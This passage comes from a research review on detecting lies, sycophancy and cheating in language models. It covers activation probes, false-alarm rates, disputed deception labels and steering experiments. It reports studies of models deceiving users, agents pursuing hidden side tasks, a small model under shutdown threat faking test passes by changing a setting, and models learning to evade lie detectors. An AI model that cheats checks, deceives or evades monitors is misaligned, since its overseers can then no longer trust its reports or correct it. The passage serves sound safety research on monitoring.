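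Atwell and colleagues found that sycophancy usually increased this error in models that already changed their estimates too much. In models that changed them too little, it could accidentally bring the estimate closer to the right value. Similarly, an alarm based on a shortfall in conflict could miss a model that agreed too readily if a confusing prompt added enough unrelated conflict to bring the reading back to normal.

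### Harmless causes of a low reading

Even a well-designed alarm would have to deal with low readings that have innocent explanations.

| Cause | Why conflict may be low | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | No other answer is plausible | Compare questions of similar difficulty |
| Memorised fact | The model recalls one answer strongly | Include true facts that are just as familiar |
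| Warranted updating | Good evidence has replaced the old answer | Include cases where the new information is correct |
| Fiction or role-play | The model isn't trying to state the truth | Include stories and characters with no victim to mislead |

Smith and colleagues show how hard it can be to distinguish updating from role-play. When they told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to get the model to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed what the model believed about itself.

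In contrast, Gemini usually dropped the characters it played in MASK, a set of prompts meant to test honesty. In one prompt, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a possible security breach from the president. Gemini described the agent snapping to attention with his heart racing, as if it were writing a story. When told to stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

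The mix of harmless cases can affect the number of false alarms as much as the alarm does. Suppose that 5% of the harmless answers in the opening example are fiction, and the alarm flags 20% of those but only 0.06% of the rest. Fiction alone would cause 9,990 false alarms, as many as if the alarm flagged 1% of all harmless answers. The study of hijacked agents found a similar effect with real detectors. With attacks making up 2% of runs, 11.7% of one detector's alarms were real if the other runs were ordinary, but only 3.9% were real if the other runs were all harmless ones chosen to be hard to classify.

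### Disputed labels

To measure how many lies an alarm catches, researchers have to know which answers are lies. Smith and colleagues describe three common reasons to doubt that an answer is a lie: the model may be responding by reflex, playing a role, or stating something the prompt has led it to believe.

In one example, a user asks a question about viruses, says that the correct answer will help them make a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. An attempt to fool the user probably wouldn't have included this explanation. The wrong letter may have been an attempt to refuse while obeying the demand for a letter.

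Researchers can label deception more confidently when a model describes its plan in its written reasoning. But if they label every other case honest, they will mislabel any deception that the model doesn't write about. A detector that only recognises talk of deception could then get a perfect score. This would be a serious problem for a low-conflict alarm, which is partly meant to find failures that leave few signs in the text.

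Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark from Kretschmar and colleagues, covers both prompted and trained lies. Existing detectors were close to chance in many of its settings, but some of its labels are doubtful. Cooney and colleagues used a model without the usual safety training to check the benchmark's questions about hazardous knowledge. Its answers differed from the official ones in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If the model's answers were correct, a perfect lie detector could appear to miss about a third of the lies.

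Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, had similar trouble with their data. They asked models questions neutrally and again under pressure, and looked for contradictions. When another model reviewed the cases with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. Many apparent cases of sycophancy were probably random, since a hint sometimes moved the model's answer away from the user's view instead of towards it.

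Even a small share of labelling errors makes it impossible to confirm a very low false alarm rate without checking each apparent false alarm by hand. *Telling FIBS* estimates that only 0.74% of the labels in its dataset of 163,000 conversations are wrong. But if those errors are spread evenly, a perfect detector would seem to raise false alarms on 0.74% of the conversations labelled honest, about 12 times the 0.06% in the opening example.

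### Detectors that fail in new settings

Research on other detectors suggests that a low-conflict alarm could work well in one setting and fail in another. One example is *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a June 2026 study of the small model Gemma-2-2B. The model had failed a coding test seven times and faced shutdown if it failed again. It could cheat, for instance by changing a setting to make its solution appear to have passed.

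The study varied the task and steered the model with emotion vectors, which gave 17 conditions. Probes on the activations at the end of the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.80–0.90 in predicting whether the model would cheat. But when the training data left out a whole condition, AUROC on that condition fell to chance level (0.49–0.52).

The probes had mostly learned to recognise which condition a run came from, which can produce a good score because cheating was much more common in some conditions than in others. For example, the model cheated 4% of the time with one kind of steering and 44% with another. With equal numbers of runs from each, a detector that identified only the condition would get an AUROC of 0.77, even though it couldn't distinguish any two runs within a condition.

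This evidence warrants some caution because the study used only one model, with 2 billion parameters, and LessWrong's automated check rejected the write-up under the site's rule against AI-assisted text. Whether the model would cheat may also have been undetermined until it started writing, in which case no probe on the prompt could have predicted it.

Other studies have found smaller drops. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a deception probe had AUROCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 in three new settings. Probes trained on those settings reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect deception, but the original probe had learned a direction that worked less well in the new settings. The five probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) had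 AUROCs of 0.57–0.72 on unfamiliar deception and caught only 1.8–7.5% of cases at a 1% false alarm rate.

More specialised detectors may not solve the problem. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for 16 types of deception and tested each one on all 16. The probe designed for a type was among the three best at detecting its own type for only eight of the 16 types.

Hopkins and colleagues trained models to identify their own lies, using half of the types of lie in the dataset. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70–0.75 on the others. Adding more types of lie to the training data didn't help. Training on one kind of feigned inability did help the models detect another, which suggests they had learned what such claims look like rather than a general sign of lying.

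*Telling FIBS* is the strongest evidence that detectors can transfer. Its probes learned mostly from artificial conversations, yet they detected agents carrying out hidden side tasks with AUROCs of up to 98.7% and 98.0% on two benchmarks. Performance on the first was still improving when the researchers had used all of their roughly 153,000 training examples. Their data was far more varied than in most earlier studies, and their best probes could combine information from many layers and tokens. But they describe false positives as a possible obstacle to real use. On one benchmark with long tasks, they had to ask the model specifically about a hidden side task because more general questions caused too many false alarms.

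All of these detectors look for signs of misbehaviour. A low-conflict alarm would also need an accurate estimate of how much conflict to expect in each new setting, so it could also fail because that estimate was wrong.

### Cheaper ways to find the same failures

A conflict measure that requires access to a model's activations should detect something that simpler methods miss. The model's output probabilities are an obvious comparison because they are very easy to collect. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) applies this standard to models that check their own answers, treating the check as useful only if it adds information beyond the output probabilities.

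Checking the text for hedging is even easier, but the signal is much weaker. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Models hedged more often when they were wrong than when they were right, but hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56.

A capable model that reads the transcript is a harder baseline to beat. Hopkins and colleagues found that large models with no special training often outperformed the team's trained detectors. Qwen3-235B reached AUROCs of 0.98–0.99. Models also judged transcripts better when asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had.

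Asking a model whether it has been truthful sometimes works about as well as using a probe. *Telling FIBS* compared its probe with a simple score based on how strongly a model leaned towards "yes" or "no" when asked that question. Across eight models with hidden goals, the median AUROC was 91.3% for the simple score and 90.8% for the probe. The probes had a clearer advantage with agents, where they were compared with a separate model that read the transcript. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25–28 percentage points more of the steps after an agent had begun its hidden task than the transcript reader did.

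The most useful test measures whether conflict readings improve a detector that already uses signals that are easier to obtain. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tests a different signal in this way. At a 1% false alarm rate, a model that read the text caught 38.8% of failures. Adding a measure of the text's unusualness raised this to 43.1%, while combining several text-reading models gave 37.0%, so the gain came from the new signal, not just from using more detectors.

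Researchers should also compare a low-conflict alarm with simple checks for sycophancy and destructive actions. They can check for sycophancy by repeating the question without the user's opinion, and for destructive actions by looking for written reasoning before an irreversible command. If conflict readings add nothing to these checks, there is little reason to collect them.

### What steering can add

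An alarm can work without measuring the cause of a failure, just as a smoke alarm detects a fire by its smoke. But a causal test would show whether a lack of conflict helps produce the failure, which could suggest a way to prevent it.

Researchers could start with cases in which a model agrees with a false claim and shows little conflict. They could steer its middle layers towards the known answer and check whether conflict rises and the model corrects the user more often. In cases where the model resisted the claim, they could suppress the known answer and check whether the model then agrees. They would need the usual control of steering in a random direction, as well as cases where the user is right, to test whether the intervention simply makes the model disagree more often.

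The cheating study shows that a signal that predicts cheating well may not be useful for controlling it. The researchers trained another probe on the model's responses and removed the probe's direction from the model's activations as it wrote. Averaged over three conditions, the cheating rate didn't change by one AI judge's ratings and fell 9 percentage points by another's, mostly because of one condition. With only 30 to 50 runs per condition, the study could have missed a moderate effect in any one of them. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that what works for detecting deception does not always work for controlling it.

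Changing a signal in both directions can reveal a misleading result. In the cheating study, strengthening a single feature linked to cheating and removing it each increased cheating by about 25 percentage points. If the feature had controlled cheating, the two changes should have had opposite effects. The interventions probably disrupted the model's deliberation in general.

Steering results also need testing in new settings, because the same vectors can have opposite effects on different tasks. Adding vectors for calm and confidence raised cheating from 26% to 44% on one task. On another, where the model could copy a stored answer, the same vectors at the same strength lowered cheating from 46% to 8%.

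A signal that passes these tests can still become uninformative if developers train against it, because a model may learn to evade the detector instead of becoming more honest. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* examines this risk.
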